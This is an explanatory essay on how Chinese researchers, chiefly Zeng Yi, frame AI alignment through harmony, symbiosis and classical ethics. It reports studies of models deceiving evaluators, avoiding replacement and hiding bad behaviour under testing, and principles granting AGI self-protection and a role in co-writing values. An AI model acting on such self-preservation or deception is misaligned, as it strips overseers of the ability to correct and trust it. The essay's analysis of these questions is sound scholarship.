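# Presenting AI alignment to Chinese audiences through Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ethics

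## The alignment problem and the Chinese ideas used to describe it

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or humanity intend, even when people find the system hard to supervise. The field developed largely in English-language computer science and philosophy. Some researchers in China, especially Zeng Yi in Beijing, describe the aim as harmony between humans and machines, or as symbiosis (*gongsheng*, 共生), a shared life that benefits and shapes both. They draw on Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ethics to describe what a safe AI would be like. Judging their approach requires some knowledge of both the engineering problem and the classical texts.

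### Alignment, superalignment and loss of control

An AI system can learn a different goal from the one its developers intended, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent could still find its way around, but it had learned the wrong goal because getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same reward throughout training.

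Sometimes people set a faulty goal. In another experiment from the same review, people gave AI systems feedback on their answers, and the systems became better at convincing the evaluators that they were right without being right more often. Feedback works only to the extent that the person giving it can judge the answer. Researchers therefore treat the alignment of systems much more capable than their overseers as a separate problem, called superalignment. In the survey *The Road to Artificial SuperIntelligence* (2024), HyunJin Kim and eight co-authors name two goals for it: supervision that scales with the system's abilities, and governance robust enough to keep the system in line with human values. *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization* (2025) adds that nobody can predict in what ways such a system would exceed human experts,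 so nobody can tailor a method to it in advance.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Writers often discuss loss of control and misalignment together without saying what control is, which *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticises. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They write that a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but that engineers might also control an unaligned one through sufficient safety measures. People can therefore seek safety both in the system's own aims and in the limits they put around it, and much of the argument over the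 Chinese framing concerns how far to rely on each.

Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of behaviour such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged loss of control over AI "weakly plausible". They mean that the evidence points towards the risk but comes largely from artificial tests, not that the risk is small. The systems they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grade is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

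### Duiqi and anquan

Chinese researchers can state the whole alignment problem without using Confucian concepts. The Chinese term for alignment is *duiqi* (对齐), an ordinary verb that HanyuGuide, an online dictionary for learners, defines as to align or, in typography, to justify. Its technical sense matches the English one. *Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment*, a survey in Chinese by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2024), defines the aim as making the behaviour of AI systems consistent with human intentions and values, then immediately discusses the risk of extinction.

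Sun and Wang, in *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, call value alignment (*jiazhi duiqi*, 价值对齐) the dominant approach in the ethical governance of AI, but criticise it as human-centred because it makes humanity the standard to which everything else must conform. They warn that values may come to flow from machines to people instead, beginning with deception and ending in what they call reverse colonisation. They propose treating humans and AI as two subjects in balance.

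*Anquan* (安全) causes more trouble because it can mean either safety or security. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) explains that the word blurs the distinction between the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests in English and both the cybersecurity of models and the policing of politically sensitive content. *Anquan* appears twice in the full Chinese title of a draft national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The English translators wrote "cybersecurity" for one and "safety" for the other.

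Because of this ambiguity, a Chinese statement about *anquan* needs to be read in context before it is counted as agreement with Western worries. In December 2024, 17 Chinese technology companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version rendered as "AI safety and security". Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, compares the pledge with standards that the country's internet regulator released in March 2025. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Colville concludes that political security comes first, which is a fair reading of those standards but does not settle what the word means elsewhere. When the Communist Party leadership called for oversight of AI *anquan* in July 2024, Sheehan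 noticed that the clause appeared near food and drug safety and biosecurity, and took it to mean large-scale threats to the public. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) also found growing concern about loss of control in a risk framework from China's most influential AI standards body.

### Harmony and three ideal characters

*Duiqi* and *anquan* are modern working terms. Harmony (*he*, 和) is a much older idea, and in Confucian thought it means a good ordering of things that remain different. The standard text is *Analects* 13.23. *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool* (Di Toro 2026) translates its first half as "The noble man is in harmony but does not conform [to others]". The petty man does the reverse. Harmony is traditionally compared to soup, which needs several ingredients, and to music, which needs several instruments.

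The philosopher Li Chenyang reads the line together with an older passage in the *Guoyu*, a collection of historical speeches. In that passage, as Christian Soffel recounts, the eighth-century BCE court official Shi Bo explains that harmony is different from sameness. Shi Bo praises the early kings for marrying outside their own families and for choosing ministers who would tell them when they were wrong, so this kind of harmony allows criticism of the ruler. Li says harmony takes "creative tension" to achieve and maintain.

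Officials use "harmony" more loosely. President Hu Jintao promoted a "harmonious society" from 2004, and a government expert committee called for "human–computer harmony and friendliness" in its 2021 ethical norms for AI. Under the same norms, humans remain ultimately responsible, so the phrase did not imply handing authority to AI.

The person capable of harmony is the *junzi* (君子), the exemplary or morally noble person. Di Toro describes the *junzi* as an ideal for everyone, which people approach through long study, ritual and dealings with others. The *junzi* acts from a sense of what is right, not for gain as the petty person does. A translator comments in *The Analects of Confucius* that such a person still makes mistakes but, unlike others, corrects them at once. According to *Analects* 2.12, "the noble man is not a tool", which makes the *junzi* an odd model for a product. Di Toro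 is sympathetic to Chinese AI ethics but doubts that the model can transfer to AI, because Chinese philosophers locate virtue in the heart-mind (*xin*, 心), which joins thought to feeling and to a body. She asks, "Is it possible to imagine disembodied virtues?" and leaves the question open.

Daoists begin from nature. Chapter 25 of the *Daodejing*, traditionally attributed to Laozi, says that humans follow the earth, the earth follows heaven, heaven follows the Dao (the Way), and the Dao follows *ziran* (自然), what is so of itself. Humans belong to this order and flourish by keeping to it. This is the basis of *wuwei* (无为), which means acting without forcing things and has little to do with idleness. The *Zhuangzi*, the other major Daoist classic, illustrates it with a cook who has carved oxen for nineteen years with one knife and never dulled it, because he guides the blade through the gaps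 between the joints. The *Zhuangzi* also describes the *zhenren* (真人), or true person, who neither clings to life nor dreads death and does not try to improve on heaven by human contrivance.

The central value in Buddhism is compassion for all sentient beings, meaning everything that can suffer. Di Toro distinguishes it from pity, which involves looking down on the one who suffers. Buddhist compassion is based on the connection between all beings and the suffering they share. "Buddha" means "awakened one", someone who sees things as they are, including their impermanence and the absence of any lasting self, and is no longer driven by craving. In Mahayana Buddhism, the main form in China, this insight and compassion belong together, and every sentient being has the capacity to awaken.

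The Confucian *junzi*, the Daoist true person and the Buddhist awakened one are ideals of a good agent whose character is fully formed. An engineer who wants to build such an agent, as Zeng Yi does, still has to work out which data, rewards or tests could produce one.

### Bing Song's argument

The Berggruen Institute, a research organisation with a centre in Beijing, has contributed a good deal to the current discussion. From late 2017 it brought Chinese AI scientists and philosophers together to ask, among other things, which human values machines should learn. Its *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers* describes one workshop at Peking University with sixteen speakers, who drew on Mohism and Legalism as well as Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism. A Chinese book followed in March 2020. According to the institute's announcement, *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the book had 17 contributors and ended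 with a chapter by Zeng Yi on building a harmonious society of humans and AI. The shorter English edition of 2021 has no chapter by Zeng, according to the table of contents in Warp, Weft, and Way's *New Book*.

Bing Song, who directs the institute's China centre and edited the volume, makes the general case to English readers in her essay *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*. She starts from anthropocentrism, the view that humans stand apart from nature and above it. Confucians and Daoists, she argues, inherited from the *I Ching* (*Book of Changes*) the idea that heaven, earth and humanity form a trinity and that humans prosper by following nature's laws. Buddhists hold all sentient beings equal. So none of the three traditions puts humans at the top of the universe. Song thinks this, together with a long-standing acceptance of change, explains why there has been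 "much less panic in the East than in the West" about existential risk from AI. People who have always imagined themselves among other beings, some of them more capable, such as Daoist immortals, may find it easier to accept another. She adds that all three traditions begin social improvement with self-cultivation, so humans should examine themselves before they try to build moral machines.

Song's argument is weakest where it infers the mood from the texts. She offers no survey, and she hedges with "probably" and "perhaps". She concedes that human-centred thinking is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China, which leaves it unclear how far the classics shape opinion there. She also reports that many Chinese philosophers do not expect machines to surpass human intelligence. This is a forecast about technology that does not draw on the *I Ching*, and if it is wrong, the calm based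 on it loses its justification.

Song's premise can also lead to concern about AI. She writes that AI is not a natural development, so respect for natural ways of life can mean guiding it and sometimes suppressing it, as many philosophers in China have urged. Confucian scholars seem to her the most alarmed, because robots in family life and elder care threaten the bonds on which Confucian ethics depends. A person can also deny that humans come first in the universe and still want to be able to switch off a system that has gone wrong.

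### Where the traditions disagree

Song's summary fits the Confucians least well. In the third century BCE, Xunzi ranked humans above animals, plants, and fire and water, in that order, and called them the most precious things under Heaven because they alone have a sense of what is right. Mencius, another major early Confucian, graded concern from affection for one's family, through humaneness towards people in general, to care for things. Even Zhang Zai, the eleventh-century Confucian whom advocates of harmony with AI like to quote, called all people his brothers and sisters and all things his companions, which still places people closer than things. Song builds on Zhang's line in a Tokyo lecture, *Ideas for a Changing World* (2025), where she classes AI systems as "active" things (*wu*, 物) and so as possible companions.

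Daoists distrust this kind of grading, and much else in Confucian ethics. The *Daodejing* says that people began to talk of humaneness and righteousness only after they had abandoned the great Way. A story in the *Zhuangzi* criticizes technology too. A disciple of Confucius urges a gardener to stop hauling water by the jar and use a machine that could irrigate a hundred plots in a day. The gardener replies that he knows about the machine but would be ashamed to use it, because ingenious devices breed ingenious minds and spoil simplicity.

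Buddhist compassion extends to sentient beings, so it would include an AI only if the AI could suffer, though it includes the people and animals the AI affects in any case. A Confucian can care for a machine as a thing, without a theory of machine consciousness. The Buddhist ideal also fits poorly with Confucian family duty, and Confucians long reproached monks for leaving home.

Thinkers within each school also disagree. Mencius thought people are born with the beginnings of compassion, which education develops. Xunzi thought human nature is bad and that strict rules and teaching must instill morality. Li Chenyang, as reported by Di Toro, applies both views to AI. A Mencian designer would try to give a machine a kind heart, while a Xunzian designer would devise effective rules for it. This resembles the choice between giving a system good aims and placing limits on it, and a Confucian can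 support either approach.

Li thinks the future may lie in merging with advanced AI, since Daoism never put much emphasis on what makes humans distinct. In the same Berggruen volume, Robin Wang answers that AI cannot grasp *ziran* and that machines "cannot flow like Dao".

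## How Zeng Yi builds an alignment proposal from harmony and symbiosis

Zeng Yi is an AI researcher who wants to build something like these ideals. He made his name at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he led a laboratory for brain-inspired AI. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* also lists him as a member of the United Nations advisory body on AI, an expert for UNESCO and the World Health Organization, and founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In November 2025, Peking University's Yenching Academy introduced him as a researcher at the Institute of Automation. In July 2026, the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) described him in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* as a chair professor at Renmin University's Gaoling School of AI and still head of the Beijing institute. He probably moved between those dates, so profiles that give the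 Chinese Academy of Sciences as his employer now look out of date.

### The two documents of 2019

Zeng was the lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released on 25 May 2019. The principles open with "Do Good". Harmony appears much later, as the second of five items on governance, where it means cooperation between countries, disciplines and organisations to avoid an AI race. The same item mentions a philosophy of "Optimizing Symbiosis" without explaining it.

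The Chinese central government's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, which a national expert committee issued on 17 June 2019, is the document that lists harmony first. Under its opening item, "Harmony and friendliness", developers should promote human-machine harmony. The two documents are easy to confuse because they appeared less than four weeks apart and Zeng contributed to both.

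Both say that AI should conform to human values, but not that humans should change theirs. Harmony in 2019 was therefore compatible with alignment in the usual, one-way sense.

### Tool, partner or competitor

Zeng had expanded the idea by November 2020, when he addressed the German Ethics Council. *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* traces harmony to Confucian thought of about 500 BCE and extends it from the family and the state to relations between humans and AI. Zeng's slides add two parallels, the Japanese concept of *wa* and the African philosophy of Ubuntu, which holds that a person exists through others. The Japanese parallel is awkward because Zeng glosses *wa* as "peaceful unity and conformity" within a group, yet on the same slide he urges people to be in harmony and still be different, which is close to *Analects* 13.23.

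Another slide lists three ways to see AI: as a tool, as a partner, or as a competitor or enemy. A note beside the last reads "Most Countries in Western Society", with no survey to support it. The scheme is mainly persuasion, since it makes partnership look like the attractive middle option between using AI and fighting it. Zeng put it more carefully five years later, in a November 2025 lecture. According to Yenching Academy's account, *Zeng Yi*, he described the three as possible futures and said the outcome depends above all on how people build AI now.

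An example in the 2020 slides helps explain Zeng's later research. Food-delivery companies in China used software that kept shortening the time riders had for each order, and riders broke traffic rules to keep up. Zeng argued that the software only processed information, without understanding what speeding up meant for a rider or what it means to kill someone. It was a tool with no hostility toward anyone, but it put people in danger. Zeng concluded that a safe machine would have to understand and care about the people it affects.

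In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, a later, undated set of slides, Zeng writes that advanced AI should become a *junzi*, a *zhenren* or a Buddha. The slide does not cover how these ideals of character differ or how to produce any of them.

### The principles of 2023

Zeng, Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun set out the terms of the partnership in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023). They separate today's AI, which they call lifeless, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans in every cognitive function, and superintelligence, which would surpass them. They write that AGI and superintelligence "have life". They make this part of their definition without arguing for it, but the claim is important because they go on to give these systems the standing of fellow members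 of society.

The drafters give AI and humans separate duties:

- **AGI and superintelligence** should equal or exceed humans in empathy and altruism. They should not harm people or stand by while people come to harm, and they should obey human laws. They should protect their own existence as long as this endangers nobody else and no court has lawfully decided against it.
- **Humans** should not do to other kinds of life what they would not want done to themselves, a rule familiar from the *Analects*. They should check and verify the systems they create. They should respect an AI's privacy, provided the AI poses no actual challenge to human safety. They should not threaten the survival of AGI for their own benefit, except in the case of an extreme existential risk to humanity.
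- **Both** should respect each other's values, rights and autonomy, settle conflicts through empathy, and write the laws of the shared society together.

The drafters expected superintelligence to surpass humans in empathy and altruism because it would surpass them in every cognitive function. That inference is doubtful, because a system can recognize what people feel without wishing them well. Zeng takes this problem seriously in his next major paper.

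### Super co-alignment

In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), Zeng, Zhao and colleagues base an alignment proposal on symbiosis. They start from a limit of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model to give answers that people rate highly. The method fails once people can no longer judge the answers.

One existing remedy, weak-to-strong generalisation, uses a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that in one experiment a GPT-2-level supervisor recovered much of GPT-4's ability. But they object that a strong model may learn to deceive a weak supervisor, and that a real superintelligence may have no motive to keep learning from one. Their own plan has three parts.

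**External oversight** means that people, and tools they direct, evaluate, correct and limit the system. An automated evaluator would compare the system's values with human values along several dimensions. Where they differed, interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, would locate the cause so that people could correct it. The safeguards would change as AI develops and human values change, and humans would keep the "ultimate decision".

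**Intrinsic alignment** aims for good conduct that comes from the AI's own sense of self and empathy. The AI first needs a self, which includes perception of its own body, a store of experience and awareness of what its actions cause. It can then acquire theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want, and affective empathy, the ability to share what they feel. Zeng and colleagues expect moral intuition to develop from these capacities, followed by moral reasoning and altruistic behaviour. They compare the process to teaching a child and want it to begin while AI is still weak enough to control.

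The internal and external parts of the proposal are meant to compensate for each other's faults. A system with a good theory of mind can work out what people want but also how to deceive them, and Zeng and colleagues cite evidence that language models can already induce false beliefs in others. They also expect an AI acting on its own sense of justice to depart from human preferences in hard moral cases. So it needs outside limits, but they argue that with those alone it would comply only on the surface. In Li Chenyang's terms, the plan is both Mencian (a kind heart) and Xunzian (strict rules), though Zeng does not describe it that way.

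**Co-designed values** come last and apply only once AI reaches AGI. Zeng and colleagues see "no reasonable logic" by which such a system would keep to conventional human values. It would be able and willing to improve on them, and would ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist. Humans would therefore have to change as well, and the two sides would revise the 2023 principles together over generations. Co-author Chao Liu, a psychologist, had already moved in this direction in a newspaper essay, *From "Values Calibration" to "Shared Values Calibration"* (Liu, 2023).

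This part is much less developed as engineering. Zeng and colleagues do not explain how humans and a superintelligence would settle a disagreement about values, or how humans would recognise a partner that was only pretending to negotiate. They claim only that co-alignment would give a superintelligence good reasons to live in harmony with people. They say there is "no guarantee" that it will, and that failure on either side means failure overall.

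### Wang Yangming's four sentences

The 2025 paper's longest discussion of Chinese philosophy is a short passage on Wang Yangming (1472–1529), a Confucian who held that people find moral knowledge in their own minds. Late in life he condensed his teaching into four sentences, which appear in English in Zeng's undated slides.

1. "The Substance of the mind lacks good and lacks evil." This describes the mind before it forms any intention. It sounds like a blank slate, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming (1472—1529)* quotes Wang as also calling the mind's original substance the highest good. He can hardly have thought it morally empty.
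2. "When intentions are formed there is good and there is evil." The difference arises when the mind turns towards something and wants it.
3. "Conscience is knowing good and knowing evil." Conscience here is *liangzhi* (良知), an innate moral knowledge. *Wang Yangming's Dissent from Zhu Xi* (2022) explains that it does not derive from experience of the outside world, so moral training consists in recovering it.
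4. "Moral Knowing is to do good and eliminate evil." Wang's own term in this line is *gewu* (格物), which he understood as "rectifying things". Someone who has recovered conscience uses it to put right what is wrong. For Wang, knowledge and action are one.

Zeng and colleagues apply the first three lines to language models. Before training, an AI has neither good nor evil in it. Training on human data puts both in. Human feedback is then supposed to teach the model to know good from evil, but they think it cannot, because knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and thinking requires a self. They support the last step with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". They do not propose a test for whether a system understands.

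They leave out the fourth line, which is about action and so comes closest to what they want from a moral AI: to do good unprompted. Their two experiments on altruism would have been obvious candidates to pair with it.

The third line fits badly. Made in China Journal's *The Trouble with Wang Yangming* describes *liangzhi* as locating the ultimate source of moral authority in the individual's own mind. Human feedback imposes authority from outside, which makes it about as far from *liangzhi* as a training method can get. Wang's idea is more useful to Zeng for criticizing feedback than for describing it. Even then, the analogy is incomplete because Wang thought every person already has a conscience to recover, while Zeng has to build one.

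### Two experiments on empathy

Zeng's group has tried to build a small part of his proposal. In *Building Altruistic and Moral AI Agent with Brain-inspired Emotional Empathy Mechanisms*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a spiking neural network, whose units fire in pulses as neurons do. The network has about 16,000 parameters and controls an agent on a small grid.

The agent first runs into danger itself. Its "negative emotion" neurons fire and its colour changes from green to red, and the network strengthens the connections between the feeling and the colour. When it later sees another agent turn red, the same emotion neurons fire. These neurons suppress simulated dopamine, which serves as part of the agent's reward, so the agent gains when the other recovers. The full reward is:

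*moral reward = reward for own task + 30 × (actual dopamine firing − predicted firing)*

The agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching its own goal. To help, it must detour to another square. Zhao and colleagues set the level of empathy by inhibiting more or fewer of the emotion neurons. At 95% empathy, the trained agent helped in 10 out of 10 episodes. At 70% it helped in 5 to 9, at 45% in 3 to 6, and at 10% in none.

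Zhao and colleagues then added an agent that faked distress half the time. Over ten trials, the empathic agent carried out 124 real rescues and 63 pointless ones, and reached its own goal only four times. When it also checked whether the other agent's surroundings were really dangerous, the pointless rescues fell to zero and it reached its goal every time. They concede that this worked because the deception was crude.

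In another test, three agents shared a field with ten snowdrifts. Clearing a drift earned every agent 6 points, but the agent that cleared it lost 4, so each did best by leaving the work to others. The empathic agents cleared 8.5 drifts on average. Agents trained with a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning method, cleared 4.28, and the best of the other methods, in which agents share their rewards, reached 6.71. When each agent could see only a three-by-three patch around it, even the most empathic agents cleared 6.8.

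The second study, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), recreates a Chinese children's story in six small grid worlds. In the story, Sima Guang, later a famous historian, smashes a large water vat to save a playmate who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. The environment gives no reward for rescuing anyone and no penalty for breaking vats.

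Any concern for others has to come from what the paper calls self-imagination. The agent learns how valuable each situation would be under many randomly generated goals. An agent stuck in a vat can reach almost nothing, so its situation scores badly whatever the goal. Before acting, the agent compares the action with doing nothing, and makes the comparison twice. From its own position, any loss of value counts as a side effect. From the other agent's position, a gain counts as a benefit. The training reward combines the results:

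*total reward = (task reward − α × side effects + β × benefit to the other) ÷ ((α + β) / 2)*

The weights α and β set how much priority the agent gives to avoiding damage and to the wellbeing of others. In the four worlds with a trapped person, the trained agent carried out 99.5% to 99.8% of rescues, but without the empathy term it almost never rescued anyone. In the simplest world, where nobody was trapped, the full agent left 99% of the vats intact, while the version without the side-effect term broke nearly all of them. In another world with nobody to rescue, the full agent left only two thirds of the vats intact.

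Both studies show that a reward calculated from another agent's situation can lead an agent in a toy world to help others to its own detriment. They support the larger theory less strongly. "Intrinsic" here means that the agent computes part of its own reward, but the researchers chose the formula, the weights and, in the first study, the exact level of empathy. Tong and colleagues write that their environment is not complex enough and that their mechanism does not depend on the agent understanding morality. The 2025 paper holds that knowing good requires understanding, so by its standard these agents do not yet know good from evil. It nevertheless cites both studies as initial demonstrations of moral intuition and reasoning.

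### Where the parts come from

Chinese philosophy gives the proposal its goal, its models of character and the passage on Wang Yangming, but it contributes very little to the experiments. Tong and colleagues could have used a burning house instead of the vat without changing their algorithm, which adapts Attainable Utility Preservation, an existing safety method for discouraging side effects. Zhao and colleagues draw on research into mirror neurons and dopamine. They present their moral rule, that an agent should never remain indifferent to others in distress, with references to Western duty-based ethics and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

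The 2025 paper is similarly mixed. Its automated testing and interpretability are standard alignment research. Its account of how morality develops comes from the neurophilosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to mammals caring for their young and then extending that care to mates, kin and groups. The paper does not mention the parallel with Mencius's graded concern.

The idea of co-designed values draws more on harmony than the other parts of the proposal do, because it treats AI as a different kind of being that people should live with on agreed terms. But the argument still depends on a forecast about what a superintelligence would want, which someone could make without knowing Confucian thought.

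### Red lines and human control

Zeng's documents keep a good deal of human control over AI, though his language of partnership can suggest otherwise. The undated slides include the heading "No Giving Up of Meaningful and Sufficient Human Control", with a link to a statement on AI red lines by an international group of scientists. In the same slides, Zeng warns that AI able to evolve by itself might exploit human weaknesses, change its goals, or deceive and destroy people without their noticing. External oversight in the 2025 paper includes "inviolable red lines", such as human safety. According to Guancha, Zeng was still insisting in July 2026 that humans must control AI.

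Zeng wants red lines for humans too. On one slide, he asks whether human control might itself bring catastrophe, and links to a Future of Life Institute film about military AI. He argues that keeping a person in charge does not help if that person uses AI recklessly.

The proposal is less clear about how long human control should last. Zeng and colleagues reserve the ultimate decision for humans, and they also want AGI to help write the values both sides will live by. They say cooperative alignment has to begin while AI remains controllable, but they do not specify who would decide that a system was ready to help write the values, or whether humans could still overrule it afterwards.

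## Does the framing help AI safety to be heard in China?

The language of harmony might be useful for persuasion, whatever its merits as philosophy. If warnings about AI sound foreign in China, people there may listen more readily to the same warnings in Confucian or Daoist terms. This argument tends to turn up in fragments, so it has to be reconstructed. It needs four premises:

1. Chinese audiences hold the assumptions found in the classics. Bing Song argues this in her essay when she credits ancient thought with the lack of panic over AI. *Ethical Roots of Chinese AI*, a note on the Effective Altruism Forum, also traces Chinese AI development to Confucianism and Taoism, though alongside Legalism and communism.
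2. The usual safety message fails because it sounds foreign. Lily Kuo of the *New York Times* wrote about Chinese scepticism in September 2026. A caption in the reprint, The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), describes doomsday warnings as "remote and distinctly Western" to many in China.
3. Recasting the message as harmony lowers resistance. This circulates mainly as advice on AI safety forums, where people suggest appealing to harmony and nature.
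4. People who accept the recast message have accepted the safety claim: advanced AI could escape human control, and people must act to prevent it. Advocates of the framing tend to take this for granted.

### How traditional are Chinese attitudes?

*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, a 2024 paper by Xiao Ge and colleagues, provides the best evidence that culture matters here. In its two surveys, Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI and more important to connect with it than European Americans did. This fits Song's account, but the surveys do not show that Confucian or Daoist ideas caused the difference. They may even be evidence against using the framing to promote AI safety, because people who care less about controlling AI could be harder to alarm about losing control of it, whatever vocabulary is used.

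Other observers emphasise different traits. In *On Social Reality in China*, the Chinese-American blogger alkjash (2026) stresses shame and "face", a deep cynicism about human nature, and a nationalism that grew out of humiliation by foreign powers. In this account, people value strength and competence above kindness, so the *junzi* would be hard to promote as a model for AI. alkjash presents the post as a collection of intuitions and anecdotes, having left China at four and relying largely on older emigrants and Chinese popular fiction. But Song's generalisation is no better supported, and the two accounts can hardly both describe the typical Chinese reader.

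### Chinese readers of Western warnings

Kuo's article opens with a different reason for calm, based on confidence in the state rather than the ideas of Laozi. If an AI went rogue, Beijing could shut it down, cut off the internet and round up those responsible. An AI-generated summary printed with the article does mention a Chinese view of AI as part of nature, but it mentions strict government control first.

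The claim that foreign warnings get no hearing has a more serious problem. In AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a researcher on a fellowship with the Centre for the Governance of AI examined how mainland Chinese media had covered four Western essays:

- "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which argues for an American "Manhattan Project" to stay ahead in AI
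- "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, on how states might deter each other from building superintelligence
- "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, a scenario of a US–China race
- "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on the main risks of powerful AI

All four essays predict superintelligence within a few years, and none was written to suit Chinese tastes. The researcher found 61 primary sources, 85% of which took no position on the essay they discussed. "AI 2027" and Amodei's essay each drew more than 20 articles and probably reached over a million readers. "Superintelligence Strategy" drew only six articles. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, discussions of Amodei's essay had nearly 280,000 views. One user there compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front has already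 gone over a cliff.

Chinese editors adapted the essays mostly by removing the politics. The study doesn't report anyone adding the idea of harmony to make the argument more appealing. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the US and China, a central theme of all four essays. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay. One translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. The researcher attributes these changes mainly to self-censorship by writers and editors, and partly to readers being more interested in technology than geopolitics.

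AI Frontiers goes further than its own figures support when it calls the coverage "sympathetic", because a neutral summary is not agreement. People who open a thread on superintelligence are already interested in it, so the figures are little guide to the views of officials or the wider public. An earlier forum post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, is bleaker. It describes safety forums populated by expatriates who repeat Western ideas, mostly in English. Those are small specialist forums, though, while the coverage study includes outlets with millions of followers. The study is fairly strong evidence that foreign wording does not prevent AI safety from being heard in China. It cannot show whether other wording would have won more people over, because all four essays were worded in much the same way.

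Newspapers have carried the starkest warnings too. In September 2026 the state-run *Global Times* reported three Anthropic researchers' fears that AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated by David Cowhig, 2026). *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), published in the same Singapore newspaper two weeks before Kuo's piece, reported that these warnings had drawn attention in China and that policymakers there were already preparing for some of the same risks.

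### What Zeng tells Chinese audiences

Zeng is the obvious person to appeal to harmony when addressing a Chinese audience, but twice in 2026 he did not. On 9 January the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published his dialogue with Peng Fei, one of its commentators, as *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why is the world paying attention to superintelligence?"). Zeng said the core risk was alignment failure and loss of control. He cited research in which language models used deception to avoid replacement and hid bad behaviour when they detected that they were being tested. He said that safety must be the "first principle" of superintelligence, that human feedback would probably not work on it, and that slowing down a little was better than rushing into disaster.

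In the *People's Daily*, he presents his idea of intrinsic alignment without using the words for harmony and symbiosis. He hopes a superintelligence will develop moral intuition, empathy and altruism of its own accord. So he could present the central idea of his proposal to a mass Chinese readership without the classical framing. He did adapt to the newspaper by praising China's call for a "community with a shared future for humanity". This is current diplomatic language, and is probably more effective there than a quotation from Mencius would be.

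The English version was milder than the Chinese one. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) printed excerpts in February that kept the call to slow down but dropped the research on deception and the sentence naming loss of control as the core risk. If Chinese readers needed gentler treatment than foreigners, one would expect these cuts in the Chinese version instead.

Guancha quoted Zeng as telling the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July that AI had always posed a risk of replacing humans and causing their extinction, because people had not yet found a way to stop it exploiting human weaknesses. He said that no AI could ever be mathematically proven safe, so people should never let it make their decisions. He also called AI a tool that should assist humans, although he favours "partner" among the three roles he distinguishes for AI (tool, partner and competitor). The forum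 was international, so he may have been speaking partly to foreigners, but Guancha's readers are Chinese and its editors put extinction in the headline.

Other Chinese experts have raised the concern too, so it isn't simply something Zeng brought back from abroad. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor and chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about advanced AI as early as 2015. In Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries reports that many experts on both sides share similar concerns. Loss of control is among the subjects they discuss.

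### Warnings in the Party's own press

The Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further in November 2026 with an article on the dangers of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. As summarised in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the article warned that AI might pursue aims that conflict with what people expect of it, and so put humanity's existence at risk. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The idea of an intelligence explosion is common in the English-language debate, but some Chinese readers took the phrase more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. The article may represent only the journal's view, and it does not call for a slowdown.

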